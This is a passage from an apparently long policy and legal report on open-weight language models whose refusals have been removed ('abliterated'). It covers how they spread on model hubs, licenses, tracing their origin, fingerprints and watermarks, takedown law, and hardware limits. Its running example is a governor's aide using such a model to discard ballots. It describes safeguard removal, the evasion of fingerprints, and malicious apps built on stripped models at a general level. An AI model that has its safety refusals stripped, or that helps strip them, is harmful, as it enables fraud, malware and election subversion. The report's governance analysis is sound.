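Alternatively, the neighbor could argue that the model was defective from the start because its refusals were so easy to remove. The European Union directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act contributed to the damage, and its preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security flaw. This rule avoids much of the American argument about superseding causes. But the neighbor would have to convince the court that the public is entitled to expect refusals that survive retraining, even though no open-weight model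 reliably has them.

She would also have to show that the developer marketed the model. According to the preamble, putting free software in an open repository counts as marketing only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services may well meet this condition, while a university probably would not.

None of this would help the voters in the governor's two hostile counties. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to their property or data, and a voter whose ballot the governor's officials threw out has suffered none of these.

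### Modifiers nobody can find or collect from

If the enthusiast has $10,000 in savings, he can pay at most 1% of the neighbor's damages. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, showed in 1986 that people who cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it. Anonymity makes this worse because a modifier who expects never to be found has no reason to worry about damages.

The directive reduces the problem by letting the neighbor collect the full amount from any liable party, which can then try to recover a share from the others. Commercial distributors also become liable if they cannot name a responsible business in the EU, or their own supplier, within a month of her request. A company that sells models from unknown uploaders would therefore want to record where each file came from. The same rule can apply to online platforms where consumers buy from traders, but a site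 offering free downloads does not fit that description well.

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace critical harms to the model or derivative that caused them. That would help a court identify the model, but someone would still have to find the person who altered it.

A legislature could also make the developer pay for any harm caused by modified versions of its model. The neighbor would be compensated, and developers would have a strong reason to filter dangerous knowledge out of their training data. But developers would be paying for harm done by strangers they cannot monitor, so many would probably stop publishing capable models.

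A compensation fund seems better for victims like the neighbor. The European Union directive allows member states to set up such schemes when nobody liable can pay, preferably without public money. EU countries already have bodies that compensate people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers, usually with money from motor insurers. A similar fund for AI could charge developers and commercial deployers. The fund would not deter the enthusiast. Careful developers would also subsidize careless ones unless the charge depended on how each model performed in tests before release.

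### Making removal an offense

A modifier with no money to lose might still fear prosecution. The American Clean Air Act is a precedent. It prohibits people from knowingly disabling a vehicle's emission controls, even on their own vehicle, and from selling parts whose main purpose is to defeat those controls. Like the safety behavior required of a model, emission controls mostly protect people other than the owner.

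The ban on removing emissions controls has not stopped the practice. In 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that people had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over a decade. The agency has concentrated on companies that make and sell the parts, which are easier to find than individual owners. Senator Warner's proposed ban on software for bypassing AI safety controls takes the same approach, but that software is free, and a single copy can be duplicated for everyone who wants it.

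Copyright law provides a closer comparison. Since 1998, American law has banned breaking many digital locks on copyrighted works and distributing tools to do so. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that code is speech, but upheld the order because it targeted what the program did. By then, many other sites had copies. A ban on publishing models stripped of their safeguards might survive a free speech challenge on similar grounds and still fail to remove the files.

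The most practical offense would cover people who publish or sell a model knowing that someone has deliberately removed a legally required disposition from it. Prosecuting people for private removal would require searching their computers. Requiring knowledge would protect the hospital, and an exemption could let researchers share stripped models with each other. Limiting the offense to required dispositions would protect people with good reasons to remove other refusals, such as the Hugging Face staff who encountered overcautious models while investigating an attack.

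The offense could also help people who sue. In many American states, a person who breaks a safety statute counts as negligent if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of injury that followed. The neighbor would then not have to prove that publishing the stripped model was careless, but she would still have to find the publisher and prove causation.

The governor's aide would not be guilty of this offense, because he only downloads a model that somebody else has stripped of its safety behavior. To cover him, the legislature would have to prohibit officials from knowingly using such a model for government work. Such use would be easier to prove than private removal, since investigators could search the state's own computers. But the case would need a prosecutor who does not answer to the governor.

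## How do stripped models spread, and do licenses follow them?

About a thousand accounts publish stripped models on Hugging Face, and a few accounts make most of the compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. License terms do little to stop this. Most popular open-weight models have licenses that allow any use, and when a license does restrict use, mention of the restriction often disappears after the model has been modified once or twice. An investigator who has a model's weights can usually tell which original it came from, but not who stripped it or who has used it.

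### Producers and redistributors

The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with stripped models and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published, then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 classified 3,471 as original stripped models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 as compressed copies of such models. Most of the rest were false hits.

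The people who strip models and the people who copy them are mostly different. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers, who remove the safety behavior, and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed, and 61% of the producers had published only one stripped model.

Three redistributors made 52% of the copies. The largest made 2,905 and takes requests from the public. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind and seems to include stripped ones only incidentally. An offense that requires knowledge might not cover that redistributor, because no one may have checked what its software was converting.

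Copying makes a stripped model hard to get rid of. Other accounts have made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 stripped models, so most of them would still be available if the producer deleted the originals.

Producers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released his free tool in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool probably caused much of the increase, but not all of it. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month made in other ways or with no method stated. The count excludes models that their owners deleted before the search, so it may understate production in the earlier months.

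On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on stripped models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classified the rest as ambiguous and none as harmless, although 16% of all the applications were document-processing tools.

These figures are rough because no person checked how GPT-5 sorted the models, and the company did not measure how often it was wrong. A public application may also have no users. Evidence of what people do with stripped models on their own computers is mostly anecdotal. For example, WXXI News reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

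10a Labs names no political uses, but this is only weak reassurance, because the aide would not need special software. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group of applications, at 37%, and any of them could be used to draft a petition.

### Other counts

Other researchers have published very different totals, mostly because they counted different things. A 2025 study by Sokhansanj found 8,608 modified repositories (pages that hold a model's files), according to *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026). That total probably includes many copies, since 10a Labs dates only about 2,000 originals to before November 2025. Another 2025 study, by Lin and colleagues, started with a small set of known stripped models, used machine learning to find more, and counted 11,000.

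Hugging Face had more than 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report carried by WXXI News. The count excludes models stripped by other methods, such as fine-tuning, and probably includes copies, since people who compress a model usually keep "abliterated" in its name. The rise may partly reflect people switching from fine-tuning to abliteration.

Whether someone can get a stripped version of a particular model matters more than the exact total. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) checked ten open-weight models and found that other people had published stripped versions of nine by November 8, 2026.

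### What a license can forbid

A developer can attach conditions to the weights it publishes. Restrictive licenses usually include or refer to an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses of the model. Common entries include military use, surveillance, malware, child sexual exploitation and election interference. The ban on election interference could cover the governor's petition, though his lawyers would say that challenging ballots is an ordinary part of an election.

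A ban on certain uses does not by itself forbid removing a model's refusals. Meta's policy for Llama 3.3 prohibits intentionally removing safety measures, but the Financial Times still removed them.

Some of these licenses are supposed to bind later versions too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama 3.1 or Google's Gemma 2 has to follow the original terms. Llama 4's license also requires a derivative's name to begin with "Llama" and copies to carry an attribution notice, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) generally pass their restrictions on to derivatives, so *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) counts it as a conflict when a derivative of a RAIL model appears under a different type of license.

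Most popular models have no such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, the page where a developer describes a model, but only 21.2% of the cards referred to an acceptable use policy. Permissive open-source licenses, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, covered 61.4% of the models.

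A permissive license cannot restrict use because it already permits everyone to use the work. The Open Source Initiative, which approves such licenses, rejects any that exclude a field of activity. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work, and it lists all the conditions for redistribution. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no legal room for a separate list of banned uses. Alibaba has published such a list for its Qwen models, most of which use Apache 2.0, but the model cards don't mention it.

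Google's Gemma 2 came with a policy on prohibited uses, but *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 is under the more permissive Apache 2.0 license. If Weidmann stripped Gemma 4 as he claims, he probably broke no license term. Whoever stripped Qwen3.8-27B probably didn't either, since Alibaba also released that model under Apache 2.0.

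### Who can enforce a license

Normally only the developer can enforce its license, as a contract or through copyright, and both are uncertain. A contract needs some form of agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the retailer had merely linked to on its website. A developer that makes people accept its terms before downloading has a stronger contract claim, but the aide may get a compressed copy from a stranger's page where the terms don't appear.

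If copyright applied to a model's weights, it would bind the aide even without an agreement. But American copyright protects only works with a human author, and an automatic training process produces the weights. Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify, though no court has settled the question.

Even a developer with a good claim has little reason to sue hobbyists who make its model more popular. Suing the governor's office would be harder, because the US Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) that states are generally immune from damages claims for copyright infringement. The voters in the two hostile counties could not sue under the license because they are not parties to it.

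Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 for AI models that includes the list of banned uses. This would end the conflict between the license and the policy, but developers would still have to detect violations and be willing to pursue them. A legislature that wants models to keep a protective disposition should write the duty into a statute, so that it does not depend on whether weights are copyrightable or whether a foreign company chooses to sue.

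### How restrictions get lost

A fine-tuned model inherits most of the original's abilities through the weights, but it carries the license terms only if the modifier writes them down again. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often modifiers do so. They collected the public records of 2.14 million Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and traced just over a million links between models and their derivatives. They then followed 1,916 originals with use restrictions through 133,812 descendants.

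The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps, where a step is one modification or conversion. At that rate, about 59% would show it after one step, 35% after two and 7% after five. The stripped and compressed model in the neighbor's case was two steps from the original. Xu and colleagues' figures cover all kinds of derivatives, so people who strip models may be more or less likely than average to keep the license terms.

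Xu and colleagues also found that the public record was good enough to decide whether a restriction applied for only 38% of models after one step. That share rose somewhat over the next few steps, then fell to 9% after seven. Most of the failures were due to missing licenses, but some models had ambiguous records because the license of a model further up the chain was missing.

These results cover only the license terms that an outsider can see. A restriction doesn't lapse when someone forgets to copy it, and some visible restrictions may be unenforceable. But an office that downloads a model with no stated terms can plausibly claim that it didn't know of any.

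A hub could fill in missing licenses by requiring each derivative to inherit its parent's terms. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, this did not extend the seven-step limit until the hub had applied the rule to more than half of the models with missing licenses, because many had no ancestor with known terms. Requiring every uploader to declare a license, and treating the model as restricted if it had no terms to inherit, worked better. When applied to 75% of the missing licenses, this rule moved the limit to about 20 steps on average. The simulation did not account for uploaders who lie about the license, which people who publish stripped models have a reason to do.

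### Tracing a model to its source

The easiest way to trace a derivative is to read its model card, where the uploader can name the original model. Most uploaders have no reason to hide it, because users want to know what they are downloading. 10a Labs identified the original for all but 6.3% of its entries. But a legal penalty for publishing stripped models would give uploaders a reason to omit the original's name.

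An investigator who has both sets of weights can compare them directly, so a false or missing model card matters much less. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly compared with training from scratch, and editing out refusals probably changes them even less. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that existing methods give high similarity scores to models with a common base.

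Similarity alone doesn't show which model came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, work this out by bringing in a third model from the same family. Suppose two people fine-tune the same original for different purposes. Seen from the original, the two sets of changes point in unrelated directions. Seen from one of the derivatives, the way back to the original and the way across to the other derivative partly coincide, because both begin by undoing the same changes. The team measures this overlap on a scale from −1 to 1:

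$$C_{\text{original}} = \rho \qquad\qquad C_{\text{derivative}} = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1 - 2\lambda\rho}}$$

Here $\rho$ is how closely the two sets of changes align, and $\lambda$ is the size of the tested derivative's changes divided by the size of the third model's. If the changes are equally large and unrelated, the overlap is 0 measured from the original and 0.71 measured from the derivative. So the model with the lower overlap is probably the original.

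This test picked the right original in 95.3% of decisions on 176 models from 16 families. The correct answers came from uploaders' declarations, so some may be wrong. The formula implies that the test should reverse the order if $\rho$ is more than half of $\lambda$. That could happen when an investigator compares two models stripped with the same tool, since both may have changed in nearly the same way. Using a third model modified for some other purpose would avoid the problem.

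Often the investigator can only send questions to a suspect model, for example when a company runs it behind an app. Li and colleagues tried an existing test that needs only the model's answers. On their models, it recognized about 146 of 160 true derivatives and wrongly flagged about one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. *Stemma* (2026) proposes another such test but assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model or its interface to evade it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most methods also rely on thresholds that worked in experiments but have no guaranteed error rate. A defendant's expert would surely raise this in court.

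### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can make a model easier to trace by planting a fingerprint before release, which means training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on 11 models and 51 fine-tuned versions, and its best variant persisted through extensive fine-tuning. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reported that nearly all fingerprints survived in models with three and seven billion parameters. The fingerprints in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) also survived moderate pruning (deleting some of the weights) and compression.

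These tests mostly involve people who modify a model without trying to remove its fingerprint. Even then, *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that fewer fingerprints survived as fine-tuning data increased. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that most schemes fail completely against a determined opponent.

A watermark in the text a model writes could in principle link the governor's petition to that model, even if investigators never get to see the model. With a closed model, the developer adds the watermark while the model is writing. Whoever runs an open-weight model can turn that step off, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights.

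Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested how well such watermarks last in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They set the detector to flag 5% of unmarked texts by mistake. For one common watermarking method, the detector caught 99% of texts from the unmodified model and at least 98% after compression, but only 35% after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text. Merging the model in equal parts with an unmarked version cut the rate to 50%. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) introduced a watermark designed to survive merging.

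Gloaguen and colleagues did not test models that had been edited to remove refusals. That edit is small, so a watermark might well survive it. But the model would put the same watermark in every user's text, including text from the successor's lawyers, so finding it in the petition would not show who wrote the petition or whether the model had been stripped.

### What a regulator could prove

Suppose investigators find a model file on a computer in the governor's office. If it is an exact copy of a public file, the checksums will match. If not, comparing the weights should show which original it came from. Investigators can then send both models the same requests, including requests to invent grounds for discarding ballots, and count the refusals. If the original refuses and the model they found doesn't, they have good evidence that the required disposition is gone.

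Proving that someone removed a model's refusals on purpose is harder, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken them. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a test for traces of deliberate removal in a model's weights and internal activity. On model families new to the test, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on stripped and other models) was 89%. However, one of the test's two signals wrongly flags some harmless edits.

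That is useful for deciding which models to examine, but it is too weak to prove a violation. Suppose a regulator tested 10,000 derivatives, of which 100 were stripped, and the test correctly classified 89% of both the stripped and unstripped models. It would catch 89 stripped models and wrongly flag 1,089 others, possibly including the hospital's model for discharge letters.

Advertising a model as "abliterated" is stronger evidence of the uploader's intent. If a law punished publishing stripped models, uploaders would probably drop the word, and keyword searches like 10a Labs's would find fewer models even if just as many existed. But users and redistributors search for the same words. One of the three largest redistributors chose its models that way, so an unlabeled stripped model would probably spread less.

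None of these methods identifies a person. A regulator who can prove that a file is a stripped Llama may still have only an account name, and would need the hub's records to learn more. In the governor's case, the aide could delete the file after printing the petition, and the regulator would then have to rely on records and witnesses in the governor's own office.

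## Can model hubs be made to take stripped models down?

A legislature could make model hubs delete stripped models, but it would first have to make publishing those models unlawful. Takedown laws mostly deal with content that already breaks another law, such as a pirated film or an intimate image posted without consent. Removing a model's refusals usually breaks no law. If publishing stripped models became unlawful, hubs could delete the ones openly labeled as stripped and suspend the accounts that copy them most, though copies on other sites and private computers would remain.

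### How notice and takedown works

A site that accepts millions of uploads can't check each one in advance, so many countries excuse it from liability for them as long as it acts on complaints. Suppose a legislature has banned publishing models stripped of a required protective disposition, and a voters' group finds one on a hub. If the group sends the hub a clear enough notice identifying the file and explaining why it is unlawful, the hub can no longer claim that it didn't know.

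The hub then has to delete the file or block access to it, and tell the uploader why. The uploader can appeal, for example by showing that the model still refuses the governor's requests, and the hub restores the file if the appeal succeeds. A hub that ignores a valid notice loses its protection from liability for that file.

Losing this protection matters only if somebody has a claim against the hub. A film studio can sue over a pirated film, but the voters in the two hostile counties would have trouble suing the model's developer, let alone a hub that stored a copy. A mandate would therefore need a regulator that can fine hubs for ignoring valid notices.

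### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act follows this pattern. Article 6 protects a hosting service from liability if it doesn't know about illegal content, or if it acts quickly once it does. Article 16 requires the service to accept electronic notices, and all but the smallest platforms must also offer an internal appeal. Regulators can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act's rules, even if nobody sues.

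The Digital Services Act defines illegal content as any information that doesn't comply with EU law or the law of a member state, whatever the subject. If the AI Act prohibited publishing a model without the required disposition, the Digital Services Act's notice procedure would therefore cover stripped models without an amendment. At present, a hub can reject a notice that reports a model only for being "uncensored", because that doesn't make the model illegal.

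Even after such a change, a notice would establish the hub's knowledge under Article 16 only if a careful provider could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a model whose page advertises the removal of its refusals would probably meet that condition. A notice about an unlabeled model might not, because the hub would have to work out which model had been modified, whether the law required the disposition in that model, and whether someone removed it on purpose.

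Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store. Such monitoring would take hubs a lot of work, and a scan for stripped models would wrongly flag many of their users' intact models.

Courts can still order a hub to look for particular content. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed orders that cover identical copies of an unlawful post, as well as equivalent versions that the host can recognize without assessing them itself. Checksums would find identical copies of a model, and comparing weights would probably find compressed ones. A court would have to decide whether a compressed copy counts as equivalent.

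### American takedown rules

American hubs have stronger protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a site as the publisher of what its users upload. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues even after someone complains. The hub could therefore ignore an accurate notice from the voters' group.

Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws, so a state that tried to make hubs liable for stripped models would probably lose in court. But Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal law, so Congress could make it a crime to knowingly distribute such a model, and prosecutors could then charge a hub as well as an uploader.

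Copyright claims fall outside Section 230. Under section 512 of the Copyright Act, a site avoids damages for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a notice from the copyright owner. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the site then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. In March 2023, after the weights of its first Llama model had leaked, Meta sent GitHub such a notice against a program for downloading them, and GitHub took the program down.

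The copyright procedure is a poor way to enforce a mandate because only the copyright owner can use it. It therefore has the same problems as license enforcement, including doubt about whether copyright covers weights.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is a better precedent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties, so victims don't have to sue. Britain has also adopted a 48-hour rule for such images, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

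The American act covers only images and videos of identifiable people, so it doesn't apply to a model file, even one that can generate such images. Its deadline would also be harder to meet for models. A moderator can recognize an intimate image in seconds, but a hub has to run a model to find out what it refuses. The act's rule on identical copies would also miss compressed versions of a model.

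The act gives uploaders no right to send a counter-notice. If a mandate for protective dispositions also left this out, a governor's allies could falsely report a model that his opponents use, and a cautious hub might delete it. Honest senders make mistakes too. Jennifer Urban and colleagues found in 2016 that nearly a third of the copyright notices in a large sample raised questions about their validity. The mandate should therefore include a quick appeal and a penalty for knowingly false notices.

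### Britain's offense for image generators

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* outlaws certain models themselves. Under the Act, it is an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator", punishable by up to five years in prison. The definition covers any "thing" made or adapted to create such images or help create them, including a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of weights clearly fits.

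Offenders had been fine-tuning ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The resulting images were already illegal, but the models were not. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

The offense may not be in force yet. Parliament's bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on April 29, but the offense takes effect only on a date that a minister sets by regulation. The Act's official text still marked it as not in force on August 25.

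The act also creates a second offense, for tools that make fake intimate images. *Online Safety*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that it covers programs, services and electronic information made or adapted for that use. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on this offense. That suggests the government is preparing to enforce it, but doesn't establish that either offense is in force.

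The act treats hubs much as the EU does. A hub commits no offense by storing a generator that a user uploaded if the hub didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it knows. If a hub knowingly keeps the file, prosecutors can charge the company and any manager who consented.

A law on stripped models could copy these rules for hubs, but it would need a different definition. The British offense depends on what somebody made or adapted the model to do, and a model adapted to produce abuse images has almost no lawful use. This definition also lets the government promise, in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, that the offense won't criminalize AI developers whose ordinary models offenders misuse. A stripped text model has more lawful uses, since the same model that helps the governor's aide might also help a crime novelist.

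The law would instead have to define a stripped model by its history, as one from which someone deliberately removed a required disposition. That definition would not cover a new model trained without the disposition, so the release duty would have to cover that case.

The British act also makes defendants prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was. That burden would be too harsh in cases involving stripped models, because most users can't tell how somebody has altered a general-purpose model. Prosecutors should have to prove that the defendant knew the model had been stripped.

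### What a valid notice would contain

A notice that says only "this model is dangerous" would give a hub nothing to check. A useful notice against a stripped model would include:

- the address of the model's page, the version of the files and their checksums, since the uploader could replace the files after a complaint
- the name of the original model and the evidence for the link, such as the uploader's own statement or a comparison of the weights
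- the rule that required the original to have the disposition
- the results of the same refusal test on both models, with the settings needed to repeat it
- any evidence that the removal was deliberate, such as the word "abliterated" or the name of a removal tool
- the sender's name and a statement that they believe the notice is accurate

The hub could check most of this without trusting the sender. It has the files, so it can confirm the checksums, compare the weights and repeat the refusal test with unpublished requests.

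Suppose the original model refuses 190 of 200 requests for help with an unlawful power grab, and the suspect model refuses 20. The suspect model's refusal rate is 85 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 5, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. If the hospital's model for discharge letters refuses 170, its rate is 10 points lower than the original's, with a margin of about 6. The hospital's fine-tuning has probably weakened the model's disposition to refuse a little, but hasn't removed it.

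The law therefore needs to specify how large a drop counts as removal. It could cover models that refuse less than half as often as the original. The test should also include lawful requests, such as help with a recount, because a model with a faulty template may answer everything with nonsense, which a careless tester could mistake for compliance.

Small hubs may not have the machines to run the largest models. An independent testing body could test a model once and send every hub the result and the checksums of the files it tested. The hub could block downloads for a few days during the test. If the notice were false, the uploader would lose only those days of downloads.

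### Hugging Face's rules and removals

Hubs can also remove lawful files under their own rules. Hugging Face's content policy bans unlawful material, malware and sexual content involving children, among other things, but it doesn't ban models just because they lack refusals. Thousands of models on the site are advertised as having no refusals.

Hugging Face has occasionally acted against a model because of how it behaves. In June 2022, without a court order, it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTube creator had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously hateful message board.

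The clearest case involving stripped models is Triangle104, one of the three largest redistributors. It had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of those 10a Labs counted. Its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. Hugging Face may have removed them, but 10a Labs gives no reason for the disappearance, so it isn't good evidence of a policy against stripped models.

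European law could put some pressure on a hub even over lawful files. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce risks to elections, including risks from lawful content. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, put Hugging Face's users at more than 18 million worldwide (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The site is therefore probably below the threshold, although the act also counts unregistered visitors.

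NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but the purchase had not closed by mid-November. The companies expect it to close in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

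Huang promised that Hugging Face would continue to support open models from every developer. Hugging Face could still delete individual derivatives without breaking that promise, but NVIDIA sells chips and would have little commercial reason to delete popular ones. A legal duty to take down stripped models might work better after the sale, however, if regulators could fine a hub a percentage of its owner's turnover, because NVIDIA would have far more money at stake than Hugging Face does now.

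### Would removal make stripped models scarce?

10a Labs sees more promise in acting against redistributors than against the people who strip the models, because copies remain after the original is deleted. Three accounts posted about half of the compressed copies, so a hub that suspended them would remove far more files than one that pursued a thousand hobbyists.

Acting against the current redistributors would probably help for a while, but the count of who compresses models now doesn't measure how hard they would be to replace. Compressing a model takes free software and little skill. The largest redistributor has about 3,000 discussions with users, who could ask someone else if it disappeared. Suspending the redistributor that converts models of every kind would also remove thousands of lawful files, so a hub should delete only its stripped models.

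The disappearance of the Triangle104 account could have shown how much a removal achieves. 10a Labs states that the account's copies persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many of the 936 are still available. A better study would track downloads of the same stripped models across several sites before and after a large account closed.

Ollama may be a more important source of stripped models than Hugging Face. It is a program for running models on one's own computer, and users can install a model from its registry with a single command. Of the applications built on stripped models that 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A family of stripped models called Dolphin powers 30% of the applications, mainly because it is readily available through Ollama. Removing Dolphin from Ollama's registry might affect more new applications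 than deleting thousands of obscure files from Hugging Face.

Uploaders could also move to a hub in another country. 10a Labs did not search Alibaba's model hub, ModelScope, or self-hosted sites. A ban can also send files to a competitor in the same country. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people, users moved many of those models to Hugging Face.

The governor's aide would therefore still find a stripped model, though perhaps an older one, and the search might take an afternoon instead of five minutes. That delay is a small obstacle for someone planning to overturn an election. Takedowns would do more to discourage casual users and businesses, who want current models from a site they know. Takedowns would also give investigators a reason to ask the hub for the uploader's account records before it deletes anything.

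### What removal would cost lawful users

Some people need models with fewer refusals for legitimate work, such as testing the security of their own software. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, compared four models with their stripped versions. They wrote 30 small security tasks, such as finding a planted flaw in a program, and ran each one five times per model on an isolated computer. The stripped version of Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of its 150 runs, compared with 0.7% for the original. The stripped version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma succeeded in 10.7% of runs, and the original in none.

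The original 31B model probably did worse because it had some general difficulty with the test setup. It never refused a task, so fewer refusals can't explain the stripped version's better results. It also failed all 100 runs of ordinary programming tasks, while the stripped version succeeded in 39. When David and Gervais used a stricter version of the software that connects a model to its tools, the original failed all 50 runs because it used the tools incorrectly. The stripped version's better results are therefore weak evidence that a takedown rule would deprive security staff of much better tools.

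In the other two pairs, the stripped model did worse than the original. A stripped Qwen model succeeded in 2.0% of runs, compared with 5.3% for the original. A stripped Llama model never succeeded, while the original succeeded in 3.3% of runs. None of the Gemma models completed any of the hardest tasks, which required proof that a flaw could be triggered or that a repair had worked. David and Gervais conclude that stripped models have no general advantage, so their study is weak evidence that a takedown rule would have serious drawbacks. Hugging Face's trouble with overcautious closed models during its own investigation is more direct evidence, though it is only one case.

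A mandate limited to protective dispositions would leave people free to remove refusals about computer security. But the usual editing methods remove many kinds of refusal together, so a model made for security work would probably lose its political refusals as well. The hub could let the model's maker retrain it to refuse the governor's requests and republish it once it passes the test. This should take little work, since developers need relatively few examples to teach refusals in the first place.

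Researchers who study stripped models can't use that solution, because they need models without the disposition. Hugging Face already lets uploaders limit access to a model to people they approve. A hub could respond to a valid notice by restricting the file to vetted researchers, which would also preserve it as evidence. Any of those researchers could leak the file, but for most models a public copy will already exist.

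A legislature should write the research exemption when it writes the offense. In Britain, criminal liability for creating child abuse images had kept developers from testing whether their models could produce them, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The new act lets a minister authorize organizations to possess image generators for purposes such as testing. For protective dispositions, an independent body should choose the researchers, because a minister may be one of the people the disposition is meant to restrain.

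The British offense also has a defense for members of the intelligence agencies who are doing their jobs, which makes sense for investigating child abuse. In a law on protective dispositions, the same defense would let a state's security services keep models that refuse nothing, and a governor trying to stay in office unlawfully would need the help of those services.

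## Can inference providers and payment firms enforce the mandate?

Companies that run models for customers could enforce a mandate on the largest open-weight models, because few people own the hardware to run them. They have much less influence over models that fit on a laptop, which are probably good enough for the governor's paperwork. Payment firms can quickly pressure a business that sells access to stripped models, but not someone who downloads a free copy.

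### How much hardware a model needs

To answer at a useful speed, a computer normally has to hold all of a model's weights in memory. Compression often reduces each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, at some cost in quality. The memory needed for the weights is:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{parameters} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), so it needs about 1.4 terabytes. If each accelerator (a data-center chip for AI) has 80 gigabytes of memory, the operator needs at least 18 of them to hold the weights. The text the model is processing needs additional memory.

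Most people who want to use a model of that size have to go through an inference provider, which can refuse to run a stripped version. But a state government could buy 18 accelerators, and a small company could rent them. Renting them would cost $1,080 a day at $2.50 per accelerator per hour. The cloud company would know who was paying, but it wouldn't normally see which model the customer was running or what the customer asked it.

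Control over hosting also weakens as small models improve. If the memory needed for Kimi K3's present abilities halved every year, it would fall from 1.4 terabytes to the 64 gigabytes of a well-equipped laptop in about four and a half years. If it halved every six months, this would take just over two years. Both rates are invented, but any steady improvement has the same effect.

Many users of stripped models don't need a host. 10a Labs found that 41% of the stripped models and copies it counted had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which take up 1.5 to 4 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per parameter. The governor's aide could run a somewhat larger model on an office computer and paste in the election code. Duties on hosts would matter more for cyberattacks, where the largest models have a clearer advantage.

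### Companies that sell stripped models

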